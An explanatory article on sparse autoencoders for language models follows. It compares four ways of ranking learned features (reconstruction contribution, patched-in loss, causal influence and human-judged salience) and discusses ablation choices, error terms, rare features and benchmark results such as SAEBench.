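# Reconstruction Fidelity and Behavioral Relevance as Measures of Which Learned Features Matter

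## What learned features are and what it means to rank them

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network turns its inputs into its outputs. For language models, much of that work relies on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), small auxiliary networks that split a model's internal activity into a large set of components called features. One feature may be active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, another on bugs in computer code, and some are hard to describe briefly. An SAE can hold millions of features, so anyone who wants to detect, explain or change what a model does has to pick out a few. Researchers use four measures to do this, which can put very different features at the top: how much a feature helps to rebuild the model's activity, how much the model's predictions of ordinary text depend on it, how strongly it moves a particular output, and how clear it looks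 to a person.

### Neurons and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector of numbers for each token, called the activation. Interpreting an activation one number, or neuron, at a time often fails because a single neuron can respond to several unrelated kinds of text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes one in a small language model that was active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

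The usual explanation is superposition, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated in very small networks. A space of n dimensions has only n directions at exact right angles to each other, but the number of directions at *almost* right angles grows exponentially with n. A network can therefore represent far more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction instead of its own neuron. Because these directions overlap slightly, the concepts interfere with each other, and when one is present, others appear weakly present too. If concepts are rare, few of them occur together, so there is little interference.

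In one of their experiments, the network had two dimensions for storing five features of unequal importance. When the features were usually present, it stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. At 80% sparsity (each feature absent four times out of five), it stored four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon.

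Elhage and colleagues were careful about how far this applies to real networks. The counting part of the argument holds because, as *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) notes, a model with more features than neurons cannot give each feature its own neuron. But SAEs are also built on the hypothesis that large models store their concepts as directions.

### How a sparse autoencoder splits an activation

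The purpose of an SAE is to recover those directions from the activations alone, with no list of concepts supplied in advance. Write x for an activation. The encoder multiplies x by a learned matrix, adds a bias and sets every negative result to zero:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,x + b_{\mathrm{enc}})$$

Each entry z_i is the strength of feature i on this token. The decoder then rebuilds the activation by adding up fixed directions, one per feature, in proportion to those strengths:

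$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i z_i d_i$$

Here d_i is the decoder direction of feature i, b is a bias that is the same for every token, and x̂ is the reconstruction. The whole set of features is called the dictionary. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, stress that a feature has both encoder weights, which determine when it fires, and a decoder direction, which determines what it then adds to the activation.

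Training adjusts the weights to make the following loss small, on average, over a very large number of activations:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i$$

The left-hand term is the squared reconstruction error. The right-hand term is a penalty on total strength, weighted by λ, that pushes most strengths to zero. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) explains that without this penalty, an SAE could rebuild its input without separating anything meaningful.

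A made-up example shows the tradeoff between reconstruction error and total strength. Let x be (3.1, 3.9), let the bias be zero, and let the dictionary hold three directions: east (1, 0), north (0, 1) and northeast (0.6, 0.8). East at strength 3.1 plus north at strength 3.9 rebuilds x perfectly, with a total strength of 7. Northeast alone at strength 5 gives (3, 4), a squared error of 0.02. With λ at 0.1, the loss is 0.70 for the perfect reconstruction and 0.52 for the imperfect one, so training favors the single feature.

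The error term, x − x̂, is what the reconstruction misses. In this example, it is (0.1, −0.1). In real dictionaries, it can be much larger relative to the activation, and it may contain information that the model uses.

An SAE could lower the penalty without changing its reconstruction by shrinking its strengths and lengthening its directions to match. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) prevents this by multiplying each strength in the penalty by the length of its direction; other designs hold every direction at length one. A common alternative is to drop the penalty. In the TopK design used in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024), the encoder keeps the k largest strengths on each token and sets the others to zero, and the SAE trains on squared error alone. This fixes the number of active features directly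 and avoids a side effect of the penalty, which shrinks all strengths toward zero, even those of features that should be active. Some later methods also train the dictionary to match the model's outputs.

Dictionaries grew quickly. In 2023, Anthropic's *Towards monosemanticity* split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features. A year later, Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, then a production model. In the largest, roughly 65% of the features were dead, meaning that they never fired on a sample of ten million tokens. Spending one minute on each of the remaining 12 million or so would take a person 200,000 hours, or around a hundred working years. Even looking only at the features active on a given text still leaves too many to read, since an average of up to 300 per token means a 500-token answer can involve 150,000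 separate activations. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) note in *Position* that researchers turned to language models, which can write descriptions in bulk, because there are too many features to explain by hand. But the millions of descriptions still need to be ranked, because readers will mostly see the top of the list.

### Measuring a change in the output

Two of the four measures depend on what happens at the far end of the model. The last layer gives every token in the vocabulary a score, its logit, and a formula called the softmax turns these scores into probabilities for the next token:

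$$p_t = \frac{e^{\ell_t}}{\sum_s e^{\ell_s}}$$

Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, so a logit means little by itself. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) put the most trust in the difference between two logits, such as the logit for "Rome" minus the logit for "Paris" after the prompt "The Colosseum is in".

Next-token cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. If that token is "Rome" and the model gave it 0.8, the loss is 0.22. If an intervention cuts the probability to 0.4, the loss rises to 0.92.

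KL divergence compares two whole distributions, p before an intervention and q after it:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_t p_t \ln\frac{p_t}{q_t}$$

An intervention can leave cross-entropy loss unchanged and still produce a nonzero KL divergence. Suppose the correct token is "Rome", and the model gives "Rome" 0.80, "Italy" 0.15 and "Paris" 0.05. If an intervention swaps the last two probabilities, the loss stays at 0.22, but the KL divergence from the original output is 0.11. Cross-entropy misses the swap because it depends only on the correct token's probability, while KL divergence detects any change in the output probabilities, including changes nobody cares about.

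### Taking a feature out

Ablating a feature means overwriting its strength and running the rest of the model again. For example, if a Golden Gate Bridge feature has strength 8 on some token, we could ablate it by replacing the 8 with another value.

- Zero ablation sets the 8 to 0.
- Mean ablation sets it to the feature's average, which is 0.008 if the feature fires on one token in a thousand at that strength.
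- Resample ablation sets it to the feature's strength on another input, such as the matching token in a sentence about the Eiffel Tower.

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) sets out the case against setting the activations of model components, such as attention heads, to zero. Zero is an arbitrary choice, and it can push the model into states that it never normally reaches. Replacing an activation with a mean or a resampled value removes only the information that varies across the chosen inputs. This argument is weaker for sparse features, which are zero on most tokens and close to zero on average. It is stronger for features that are active on almost every token, because later layers may depend on the constant part of their activation.

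*The Hydra Effect* (2023) explains that mean and resample ablation can give different results in a nonlinear network, because mean ablation inserts one average value, whereas resample ablation averages the *effects* of many replacements. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) lists the replacement value, the output metric and the reference distribution as choices that change the result but that researchers often leave unstated.

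Ablation methods also differ in how they treat the error term. Liu and Deng subtract the feature's strength times its decoder direction from the original activation, which keeps the error term. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, subtract it from the reconstruction and compare the result with a run on the full reconstruction. In the toy case above, removing northeast subtracts (3, 4) either way, leaving (0.1, −0.1) with the first method and (0, 0) with the second. Both comparisons are fair because the two runs in each differ only in the feature, although later layers may respond differently from the two starting points. Comparing the ablated reconstruction with the *original* activation would wrongly attribute the effect of the dictionary's reconstruction error to the feature.

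### Four questions about one feature

With these definitions, each measure amounts to a question that someone could put about the same feature.

| Measure | Question | Unit of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction contribution | How much worse is the rebuilt activation without the feature? | Squared error |
| Patched-in loss | How much worse does the model predict ordinary text when the reconstruction that replaces its activation lacks the feature? | Cross-entropy per token |
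| Causal influence | How far does a chosen output or behavior move when someone changes the feature's strength? | Logit difference, KL divergence, or how often a behavior occurs |
| Human-judged salience | How clear and noteworthy does the feature look to a person, or to a language model standing in for one? | A rating, or a score for predicting when it fires |

Patched-in loss and causal influence are easy to confuse because both can start from the same ablation. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, set one feature to zero in the reconstruction and record the average rise in cross-entropy over text. Hoang and colleagues also remove one feature, but they record the change in the logits separately for each context. Averaging hides rare effects. For example, if a feature fires on one token in 100,000 and removing it raises the loss there by 2, average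 loss rises by only 0.00002. The feature would rank low by that measure, even though it may determine the answer on the few prompts where it fires. Average loss is therefore the wrong measure if those prompts are the dangerous ones.

Causal influence also covers interventions that no ablation can reproduce. Removing a feature does nothing on a token where its strength is already zero, but turning it up there may do a great deal. This is steering: adding a multiple of a direction to the activations in order to change what the model does. (Attribution, a cheaper relative of these experiments, estimates an intervention's effect from gradients without running it.)

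A feature's salience is usually judged from the text that activates it, which is no evidence of what the feature does. Templeton and colleagues treated two claims as needing separate tests: that the concept is reliably present when the feature is active, and that intervening on the feature produces relevant behavior. In an example from the 2026 reissue of *Scaling Monosemanticity*, one feature fired on a misspelled variable name in Python, C and Scheme but not on the same misspelling in English prose. It also fired on other errors such as division by zero, so it looked like a detector of bugs in code. Only steering showed that it had a matching effect. When researchers forced the feature to a high value on correct code, the model produced an error message for a bug that was not there. Many features pass one test but not the other. Hoang and colleagues add that even a clear and causally important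 feature may push the output in different directions in different contexts.

### Ranking features and ranking dictionaries

The rankings discussed here order features within one dictionary. Much of the published evidence instead compares whole dictionaries, often using scores with similar names. Delisle and Tan use both kinds of score and keep them separate. They score the dictionary by the share of variance that its reconstruction leaves unexplained, and by the rise in loss when the full reconstruction replaces the activation. They score a single feature by the rise in loss when that feature is set to zero. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) makes a similar split with KL divergence, measuring it once for the whole reconstruction and again after zeroing a handful of the most active features.

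The largest comparisons are of dictionaries. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, scored more than 200 SAEs on eight metrics and found that SAEs that improved on the usual proxies, sparsity and fidelity, did not reliably improve on more practical tasks. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, tested how closely the SAEBench metrics agree. The metrics ranked SAEs with very different designs in broadly similar ways, with an average rank correlation of 0.44. For close variants of one design, the average correlation was 0.08, so the rankings were nearly independent.

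This is a reason to distrust any single score, but it does not show that the four measures disagree about individual features. Two measures could order the features inside every dictionary identically and still disagree about which dictionary is best, because a dictionary's score depends on all its features together. That score is not the sum of the features' individual scores. Heimersheim and Nanda describe two components that can each do the same job, so removing either one changes nothing, but removing both breaks the behavior. Two such features would each rank near the bottom by ablation, even though the dictionary needs at least one of them.

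## Ranking features by how much they help reconstruct activations

An SAE is trained to reconstruct activations, so a natural way to rank its features is by how much each one helps. A feature's reconstruction contribution is the increase in squared error when that feature is left out. It uses only quantities the SAE already produces, so computing it doesn't require running the language model again.

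### Leaving one feature out

Let e be the error term, x − x̂. Leaving out feature i takes z_i d_i away from the reconstruction, so the error changes from e to e + z_i d_i. Expanding the square gives the rise in squared error on one token:

$$\Delta_i = \|e + z_i d_i\|^2 - \|e\|^2 = z_i^2\|d_i\|^2 + 2 z_i\,(d_i\cdot e)$$

The term z_i²‖d_i‖² is the squared length of what the feature adds. The other term depends on the dot product d_i·e, which is positive when the leftover error points the same way as the feature. This means the feature was too weak on this token, and removing it raises the error more. When the dot product is negative, the feature was too strong, so removing it raises the error less, or even lowers it if the feature fired at more than twice the strength that would have fitted best. The feature's score is the average of Δ_i over all tokens, including the many where the feature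 is inactive and Δ_i is zero.

Removing two features together adds a cross term:

$$\Delta_{ij} = \Delta_i + \Delta_j + 2 z_i z_j\,(d_i\cdot d_j)$$

Suppose an activation x is (8.1, 3.9), and two features are active, east (1, 0) and northeast (0.6, 0.8), both at strength 5. The reconstruction is (8, 4) and the error is (0.1, −0.1). Leaving out east raises the squared error by 26 and leaving out northeast raises it by 24.8, which add up to 50.8, but leaving out both raises it by 80.8. The difference of 30 is the cross term, 2 × 5 × 5 × 0.6, which is zero only if the directions are at right angles or the features never fire on the same token. So when features overlap, adding up the scores of the top hundred doesn't give their combined contribution.

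A feature's score also depends on which other features are in the dictionary, so a feature that helps in one dictionary can do harm in another. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) moves features from one SAE to another, which is possible because a reconstruction is a sum of separate contributions. An earlier version of this experiment, *Stitching SAEs of different sizes* (Bussmann and Leask, 2024), took the 1,536 features of one GPT-2 SAE and added them one at a time to an SAE with 768. It compared feature directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. Of the 657 features with a similarity of at most 0.7 to every feature in the smaller SAE, 628 lowered its reconstruction error. Of the 879 with a closer match, 598 raised it, because the SAE now counted the same information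 twice.

### Cheaper scores

In a fully trained SAE, the formula gets simpler. If training minimizes squared error alone, the dot-product term averages out to about zero, because otherwise scaling the feature's strength up or down would have reduced the error further. With decoder directions of length one, the score is then just the feature's average squared strength. (A penalty on total strength keeps strengths below their best-fitting values, which adds λ times the average strength to the score.)

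People often use even simpler scores. For a feature that fires on a fraction p of tokens, always at strength m, the firing frequency is p, the average strength is pm and the average squared strength is pm². These three scores can each put a different feature first, as with these invented ones:

| Feature | Firing frequency | Strength when active | Average strength | Average squared strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
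| A | 0.50 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.10 | 6 | 0.6 | 3.6 |
| C | 0.01 | 20 | 0.2 | 4.0 |

Only average squared strength approximates the leave-one-out score. Firing frequency ignores strength altogether, and average strength gives large activations too little weight.

Share of variance explained usually means the leave-one-out score divided by the total variance of the activations. This division leaves the order unchanged but makes scores comparable across layers. Another version uses the variance of the feature's own contribution, which is p(1 − p)m² for the features above. This is almost the same as pm² for rare features, but it is zero for a feature that is active on every token at constant strength, however large that strength is. The two versions differ in the same way as zero ablation and mean ablation, since a constant contribution could move into the bias without any loss.

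Oozeer, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Distribution-Aware Feature Selection for SAEs*, used such scores during training. They started from BatchTopK, a variant of TopK that keeps the strongest activations across a whole batch of tokens instead of a fixed number per token. They worried that rare but very strong features would crowd out features that fire often at moderate strength, so they scored every feature on each batch and let BatchTopK select only from the top scorers. On a small language model, Pythia-160M, scoring by the length of a feature's vector of strengths gave two to three times as many features that were active on over 10% of tokens. It also made given concepts easier to detect from a handful of features, although unrestricted BatchTopK still had the lowest reconstruction error. They list squared length as a separate rule, but squaring lengths does not change their ranking,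 so any difference between the two rules' results must have another cause.

### Why rare features rank low

As with patched-in loss, averaging over all tokens greatly lowers the scores of rare features. A feature that fires on one token in 100,000 and rebuilds the entire activation each time accounts for only 0.001% of the total squared length, if those activations are of typical size. A feature that fires on one token in ten and rebuilds 1% of the activation accounts for 0.1%, a hundred times as much. Dividing each score by the feature's firing frequency corrects for this, but the result is unreliable for features that have fired only a few times.

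Rescoring cannot help if the dictionary has no feature for the rare concept. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, give a theory of which concepts a dictionary of limited size will contain. They assume that every activation is a sum of a few "atomic" features from a very large set, and that the dictionary allows the right number of active features. Rank the atoms by prevalence, meaning how often each is active in the training data, and write p_i for the prevalence of atom i. Let T(m) be the combined prevalence of all atoms after the m most common. They prove that any dictionary of size m whose error is close enough to the best possible recovers atom i whenever

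$$p_i \ge C\,T(m)$$

where C is a constant that does not depend on the dictionary's size. As the dictionary grows, T(m) shrinks, so the guarantee extends to ever less prevalent atoms.

If prevalence falls with the square of an atom's rank, quadrupling the dictionary only doubles the number of atoms the theorem guarantees it will contain. In simulations, SAEs recovered many more than the guaranteed number. The theorem assumes that all atoms have broadly similar strengths when active, so in a real model, an unusually strong feature could enter at a smaller dictionary size than its prevalence suggests.

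To test the theory, Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. About 70% of the features in the 4,096-feature SAEs had a close match in every larger SAE, and more prevalent features were more likely to persist. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their features. The figure was at most 15% for principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the directions of greatest variance. Peng and colleagues have not yet run these tests on activations from inside a text-generating model.

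Experiments on artificial data, where researchers know the true features, also show that SAEs mostly recover common ones. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built activations from 3,200 features that fired with probabilities between about 1 in 16 and 1 in 300,000, and trained four kinds of SAE with 3,200 features each. All four explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the true features, and the others recovered 7–9%, almost all of them among the most frequent.

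Part of the problem may be how SAEs are trained. In *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026) report that a different learning rule can compensate for the slow learning of rare features. Their method detected more of these features on synthetic data.

This is a serious limitation for safety work. Suppose a model behaves dangerously in one conversation in a million. In a dictionary trained on ordinary text, a feature specific to that behavior would probably be missing or near the bottom of the ranking, so its absence from the top would be no evidence that the model lacks the behavior. Adding many examples of the behavior to the dictionary's training data should bring its features into the dictionary sooner, but someone would have to suspect the behavior already and be able to produce examples of it.

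### Good reconstruction from the wrong features

A high reconstruction contribution shows that a feature is useful to its dictionary. It doesn't show that the model uses the feature, because features the model doesn't use can also reconstruct activations well.

The clearest case is massive activations, which are a few values on a few tokens that are far larger than everything else in the activations. Delisle and Tan found that these values concentrate between 70% and 99.9% of the variance along a single direction in the middle layers of the language models they examined. An SAE that reconstructs this direction well gets an excellent score almost regardless of how well it reconstructs the rest. Their SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction.

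Squared error also doesn't determine which features should reconstruct a given direction. Delisle and Tan proved that when all activations lie along one direction v, infinitely many TopK SAEs reconstruct them perfectly. If an activation is a times v, with a positive, a single feature pointing along v can reconstruct it. So can two features tilted away from v by the same angle θ on opposite sides, each at strength a/(2 cos θ), because their components perpendicular to v cancel. (Negative values of a need two more features, pointing the opposite way.) Any angle below 90 degrees works, and the features can tilt toward any direction perpendicular to v. Two SAEs can therefore both reconstruct the activations perfectly without having any similar active features.

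Leave-one-out scores can greatly overstate how much such a pair contributes to reconstruction. Removing one feature raises the squared error by a²/(4 cos² θ), while removing both raises it by only a². If a is 1 and cos θ is 0.1, each feature scores 25, but removing both raises the error by only 1. The further the two features point away from the real signal, the higher each one scores. Ignoring errors along v does not solve this, because it only lowers each score from 25 to 24.75.

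Real SAEs behave similarly. In each model, between 38 and 106 features were partly aligned with the dominant direction and jointly reconstructed it. When Delisle and Tan retrained the SAE from a different random start, at most 2.6% of these features reappeared, compared with roughly half to two thirds of all features. A penalty on total strength favors a single aligned feature, because two partly aligned features need more total strength to reconstruct the same direction. In GPT-2, adding this penalty to TopK raised the share of partly aligned features that reappeared from 3% to 72% with almost no change in sparsity or error, but the number of partly aligned features also grew from 65 to about 1,300. Another remedy is to subtract the dominant direction before training and add it back afterwards, which reduced the error on the remaining variance by 0.8% to 33.9% across the models tested.

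Allowing too few active features causes a different problem, because it rewards mixing concepts that occur together. Suppose two concepts have directions at right angles, both are present at strength 1, and the SAE may use only one feature. A feature for one concept leaves a squared error of 1, while a feature pointing halfway between them leaves none. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, showed this effect on artificial data with 50 true features, of which 11 were active on average. When only five features could be active at a time, an SAE built from the true features had an error of 4.88, while a trained SAE had an error of 2.73 and its features were mixtures. In a smaller experiment, they started an SAE at the correct solution but allowed it an average of 1.8 active features instead of the true 2, and training moved it away from the correct features.

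Allowing too many active features also produced mixtures, but allowing too few affected every feature. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that most SAEs in use allow too few. In two real language models, SAEs were best at detecting known concepts with around 200 active features per token, whereas many public SAEs have fewer than 100. Peng and colleagues saw a related effect in their embedding models. As dictionaries grew, a feature for the prefix "a" weakened while features for longer prefixes such as "ab" and "ap" took over. The "a" feature recovered only in the largest dictionaries. This dip disappeared when the smaller dictionaries could use as many active features as the largest.

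SAEs that reconstruct activations better can learn worse features. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) created a test with 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions. Some features tend to occur together, and some can occur only when a broader "parent" feature does. They trained five kinds of SAE, each with 4,096 features. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose active features one at a time to fit whatever is still unexplained, reconstructed activations best but recovered the true features poorly. Matryoshka SAEs, which must also reconstruct the activation using only the first part of their dictionary, recovered the true features best despite poor reconstruction. Their features reached an F1 score of about 0.88, where 1 means that a feature fires exactly when the true one does. Classifiers trained with the correct labels reached 0.97, which shows that the activations contained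 enough information to do better.

The benchmark also suggests why Matching Pursuit does badly. When the researchers packed the same features into fewer dimensions, so that their directions overlapped more, its reconstruction improved but its recovery of the true features got worse, because it was fitting accidental overlaps between directions. Fitting these overlaps would raise its features' leave-one-out scores, which only measure how well the features fit the activations.

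### The case for the measure

Despite these problems, one advantage of the reconstruction contribution is that it takes much less compute than ablation. Ablating 12 million features one at a time on a single text takes 12 million runs through the later layers of the model. A single pass of stored activations through the SAE gives the reconstruction contributions of all 12 million, which need to be calculated only for the features active on each token.

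Ranking features by their contribution to reconstruction also requires no labels and no choice of behavior. To measure causal influence, researchers must choose an output, and a feature that matters only for a different output will rank low. The reconstruction contribution includes everything the dictionary captures, even if no one knows what the model uses it for. This makes it useful for a first survey of a layer, when researchers do not yet know what to look for. However, some of this information may hardly matter to the model. Squared error treats all directions alike, so the ranking would match effects on the output only if equally large changes in any direction had equal effects. GPT-2, for example, has a high-variance direction with little effect on its outputs.

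Finally, the measure can pick up features that ablation misses because a later part of the model compensates for their removal. A feature's contribution to reconstruction depends only on the activation at its own layer, so this compensation doesn't affect it.

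## Ranking features by the change in the model's loss when the reconstruction is patched in

Unlike squared error, patched-in loss depends on how strongly the model's later layers respond to each direction in an activation. Researchers mostly use it to score whole dictionaries, but with much more compute it can also rank the features within a dictionary.

### Patching the reconstruction in

The procedure for a whole dictionary has three steps:

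1. Run the model on ordinary text and record its loss on each token.
2. Run it again on the same text, but replace the activation x at one layer with the reconstruction x̂ on every token before the remaining layers finish the run.
3. Subtract the average loss in the first run from the average loss in the second.

Scoring feature i takes another run, in which the reconstruction lacks that feature. Write L(v) for the loss when v replaces the activation. The feature's score is the average over all tokens of

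$$L(\hat{x} - z_i d_i) - L(\hat{x})$$

A gradient shows how this differs from the reconstruction contribution. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the activation, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as the activation moves in each direction. For small changes,

$$L(\hat{x} - z_i d_i) - L(\hat{x}) \approx -z_i\,(g \cdot d_i)$$

A feature that reconstructs much of the activation may still have almost no effect on the loss if its direction is at right angles to g. A much weaker feature aligned with g can affect the loss more. The score can also be negative, because some features push the model away from the correct token.

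A feature's positive and negative effects on the loss can cancel when averaged, so it is a good idea to measure KL divergence as well. Suppose that at two places in a text, the model is choosing between two tokens and gives each a probability of 0.5. Removing a feature changes the correct token's probability to 0.8 at one place and 0.3125 at the other. The average loss is 0.69 both before and after, so the feature scores zero. The KL divergence is 0.22 at one place and 0.08 at the other, for an average of 0.15. These changes can't cancel because KL divergence is never negative.

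Like other ablations, the per-feature version takes a lot of compute. Researchers can skip texts on which a feature never fires, but finding 100 places where a feature fires means searching about ten million tokens if it fires on one token in 100,000. The gradient formula takes much less compute because one backward pass gives an estimate for every feature, but it is accurate only for small changes.

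### Loss recovered

A rise in loss is hard to interpret without something to compare it with. Many papers therefore report "loss recovered", which compares the damage from patching with the damage from setting the whole activation to zero:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{patched}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{original}}}$$

Suppose the loss is 3.0 in the original model, 10.0 with the activation zeroed and 3.35 with the reconstruction patched in. Loss recovered is 6.65/7, or 95%, but the remaining increase of 0.35 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms) is still large, because it means the probability of the correct token typically falls by about 30%.

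The score is so high because zeroing the activation badly damages the model's predictions. If the SAE reads the residual stream, the running total that each layer adds to and passes on, zeroing it erases nearly everything the model has computed so far. Almost any reconstruction does better than that. Gao and colleagues' SAE with 16 million features recovered 98.2% of GPT-4's loss by this formula, yet the patched model predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. They argued that this compute figure is the more natural measure, but calculating it requires knowing how loss falls with compute for that family of models, which is hard to establish.

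Scores also depend on the formula and the baseline. *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees*, a research log from February 2026, uses 2 − L_patched/L_original, which gives 88% for the example above. If the baseline were a milder ablation with a loss of 7, the original formula would give 91%. Percentages from different papers are therefore not comparable unless the papers also report the raw losses.

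This matters when deciding whether a dictionary is good enough to rank at all, but it doesn't change the order of features within one dictionary, since the formula divides all their scores by the same number. In the example, the missing 0.35 nats come from the error term and can't be attributed to any feature. If the best feature in the dictionary accounts for 0.01 nats, the ranking omits the most important thing at that layer.

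### How closely loss follows reconstruction

The extra runs are necessary because better reconstruction doesn't always mean lower patched-in loss. When Gao and colleagues fixed the number of active features within one SAE design and varied only the dictionary size, the rise in loss followed a smooth power law in squared error. That relationship no longer held when they changed the number of active features after training. It also differed between designs, with TopK SAEs raising the loss less than the alternatives at the same squared error.

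In some comparisons, the two measures rank dictionaries differently. *ReSAE* (2026) describes SAEs trained on what remains of an activation after subtracting a linearly predictable part. On Pythia-1.4B, these SAEs explained less of the variance than ordinary ones, but the model predicted text better when their reconstructions replaced the activations at several layers at once. The decoder directions of these SAEs also overlapped less.

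The research log compares SAEs for Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, each with eight active features per token. In a middle layer of Pythia-70M, the reconstruction explained 81% of the variance, and patching it in raised the loss by 66%. In Pythia-410M, it explained 96% and raised the loss by 76%. The squared error was nearly four times as large in Pythia-410M, but it was a smaller share of the variance because that model's activations had about 18 times as much total variance per token.

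Undertraining accounts for at least part of this result. Each SAE trained on only ten million tokens. With ten times as much training, the rise in loss for SAEs with 32 active features fell to 10% for the smaller model and 8% for the larger one, reversing their order. These results are therefore little evidence that SAEs preserve larger models' behavior less well. The retraining also showed that variance explained can barely change when the loss improves a lot. With five times as much training, the SAE with eight active features for the smaller model went from explaining 81% of the variance to 86%, while the rise in loss halved from 66% to 33%.

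### Were SAE errors unusually harmful?

In early 2024, an experiment on GPT-2 suggested that SAEs systematically lose information the model uses. Replacing an activation with its SAE reconstruction changed the model's predictions about 2 to 4.5 times as much as replacing it with a random point at the same distance from the original. The gap appeared at every layer of the residual stream and persisted when the experiment altered only one token's activation.

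Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, confirmed the gap but questioned the comparison with random directions. Real activations vary a great deal along some directions and hardly at all along others, so moving them in a random direction may mostly make changes that have little effect on the model's output. They therefore moved activations along more realistic directions, such as the difference between two activations from other texts. If activations are sums of features, such a difference is a combination of real features.

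An earlier study tried something similar by moving each activation toward another real one, which also subtracts part of the original activation. Lee and Heimersheim found that this subtraction has a large effect of its own, and their directions avoided it.

Most of the gap disappeared when SAE errors were compared with perturbations of equal size in realistic directions. At layer 6, the average effects were almost the same, although the comparison varied considerably between layers. The original measurement held up, but it mostly no longer supported the conclusion that SAE errors are unusually harmful. Lee and Heimersheim also warn that averages may oversimplify the result, because the pattern was less clear for individual activations.

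Errors of the same length can have very different effects, which matters when ranking features. The effect of removing a feature may also depend on the activation it is removed from. GPT-2's real activations sit on plateaus, where small changes barely affect the output. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* tested artificial activations built from SAE features and found that they lacked these plateaus, even when they matched some of the statistics and geometry of real ones. If reconstructions also lack plateaus, removing a feature from one could have a larger effect than removing it from the original activation.

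### What the error term contains

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the error term of SAEs for two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. They fitted a matrix to predict the error from the original activation. If an SAE simply lacks some features, the error is roughly the part of the activation along the missing directions, which a matrix can extract. If the SAE's features fire at the wrong times or strengths, the error should be harder for a matrix to predict.

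About half of the error was predictable in this way, though the figure ranged from 15% to 72% depending on the SAE. In the middle layers studied, increasing the dictionary size while keeping the number of active features fixed reduced the predictable part but left the rest roughly constant. This suggests that the predictable part, unlike the rest, contains features that a larger dictionary could learn.

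Two further experiments support this, though the differences were modest. A new SAE trained on the predictable part left 54% of its variance unexplained, compared with 59% for one trained on the unpredictable part. Its features were also about five percentage points easier for a language model to explain. A better method for choosing feature strengths reduced the total error slightly but barely changed the unpredictable part.

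When Engels and colleagues added either part back to the reconstruction, the loss fell roughly in proportion to the size of that part. Larger SAEs also tended to fail on the same tokens as smaller ones. A larger dictionary is therefore unlikely to bring everything that affects the loss into the ranking, at least if the number of active features stays fixed.

### SAEBench and practical performance

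A dictionary can preserve the model's predictions and still be of little practical use. SAEBench, by Karvonen and colleagues, tests for this. Its SAEs covered seven designs, with dictionaries of about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 features and between 20 and 1,000 active features per token. They came from middle layers of Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M. The metrics were:

| Metric | What it tests |
|---|---|
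| Loss recovered | Does the model still predict text well with the reconstruction patched in? |
| Automated interpretability | Can a language model use a description of a feature to predict when it fires? |
| Sparse probing | Can one feature, or a few, detect a known concept? |
| Feature absorption | Does a general feature, such as "starts with S", fail on some words because other features have taken them over? |
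| RAVEL | Can an intervention change one fact about a city, such as its country, without changing its language? |
| Unlearning | Can suppressing features lower scores on a biology test without lowering other scores? |
| Spurious correlation removal | Can removing features stop a profession classifier from relying on gender? |
| Targeted probe perturbation | Does removing one class's features harm only the classifier for that class? |

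Loss recovered did not predict the other scores well. Matryoshka SAEs came fifth of the seven designs on loss recovered with fewer than 100 active features, but they did best on five of the eight metrics in the usual range of 40 to 200. Standard ReLU SAEs were worst on loss recovered, but those with more than 200 active features were the best at detecting a concept from a single feature. Larger dictionaries recovered more loss in every design, but in most designs they scored worse on absorption and on removing spurious correlations.

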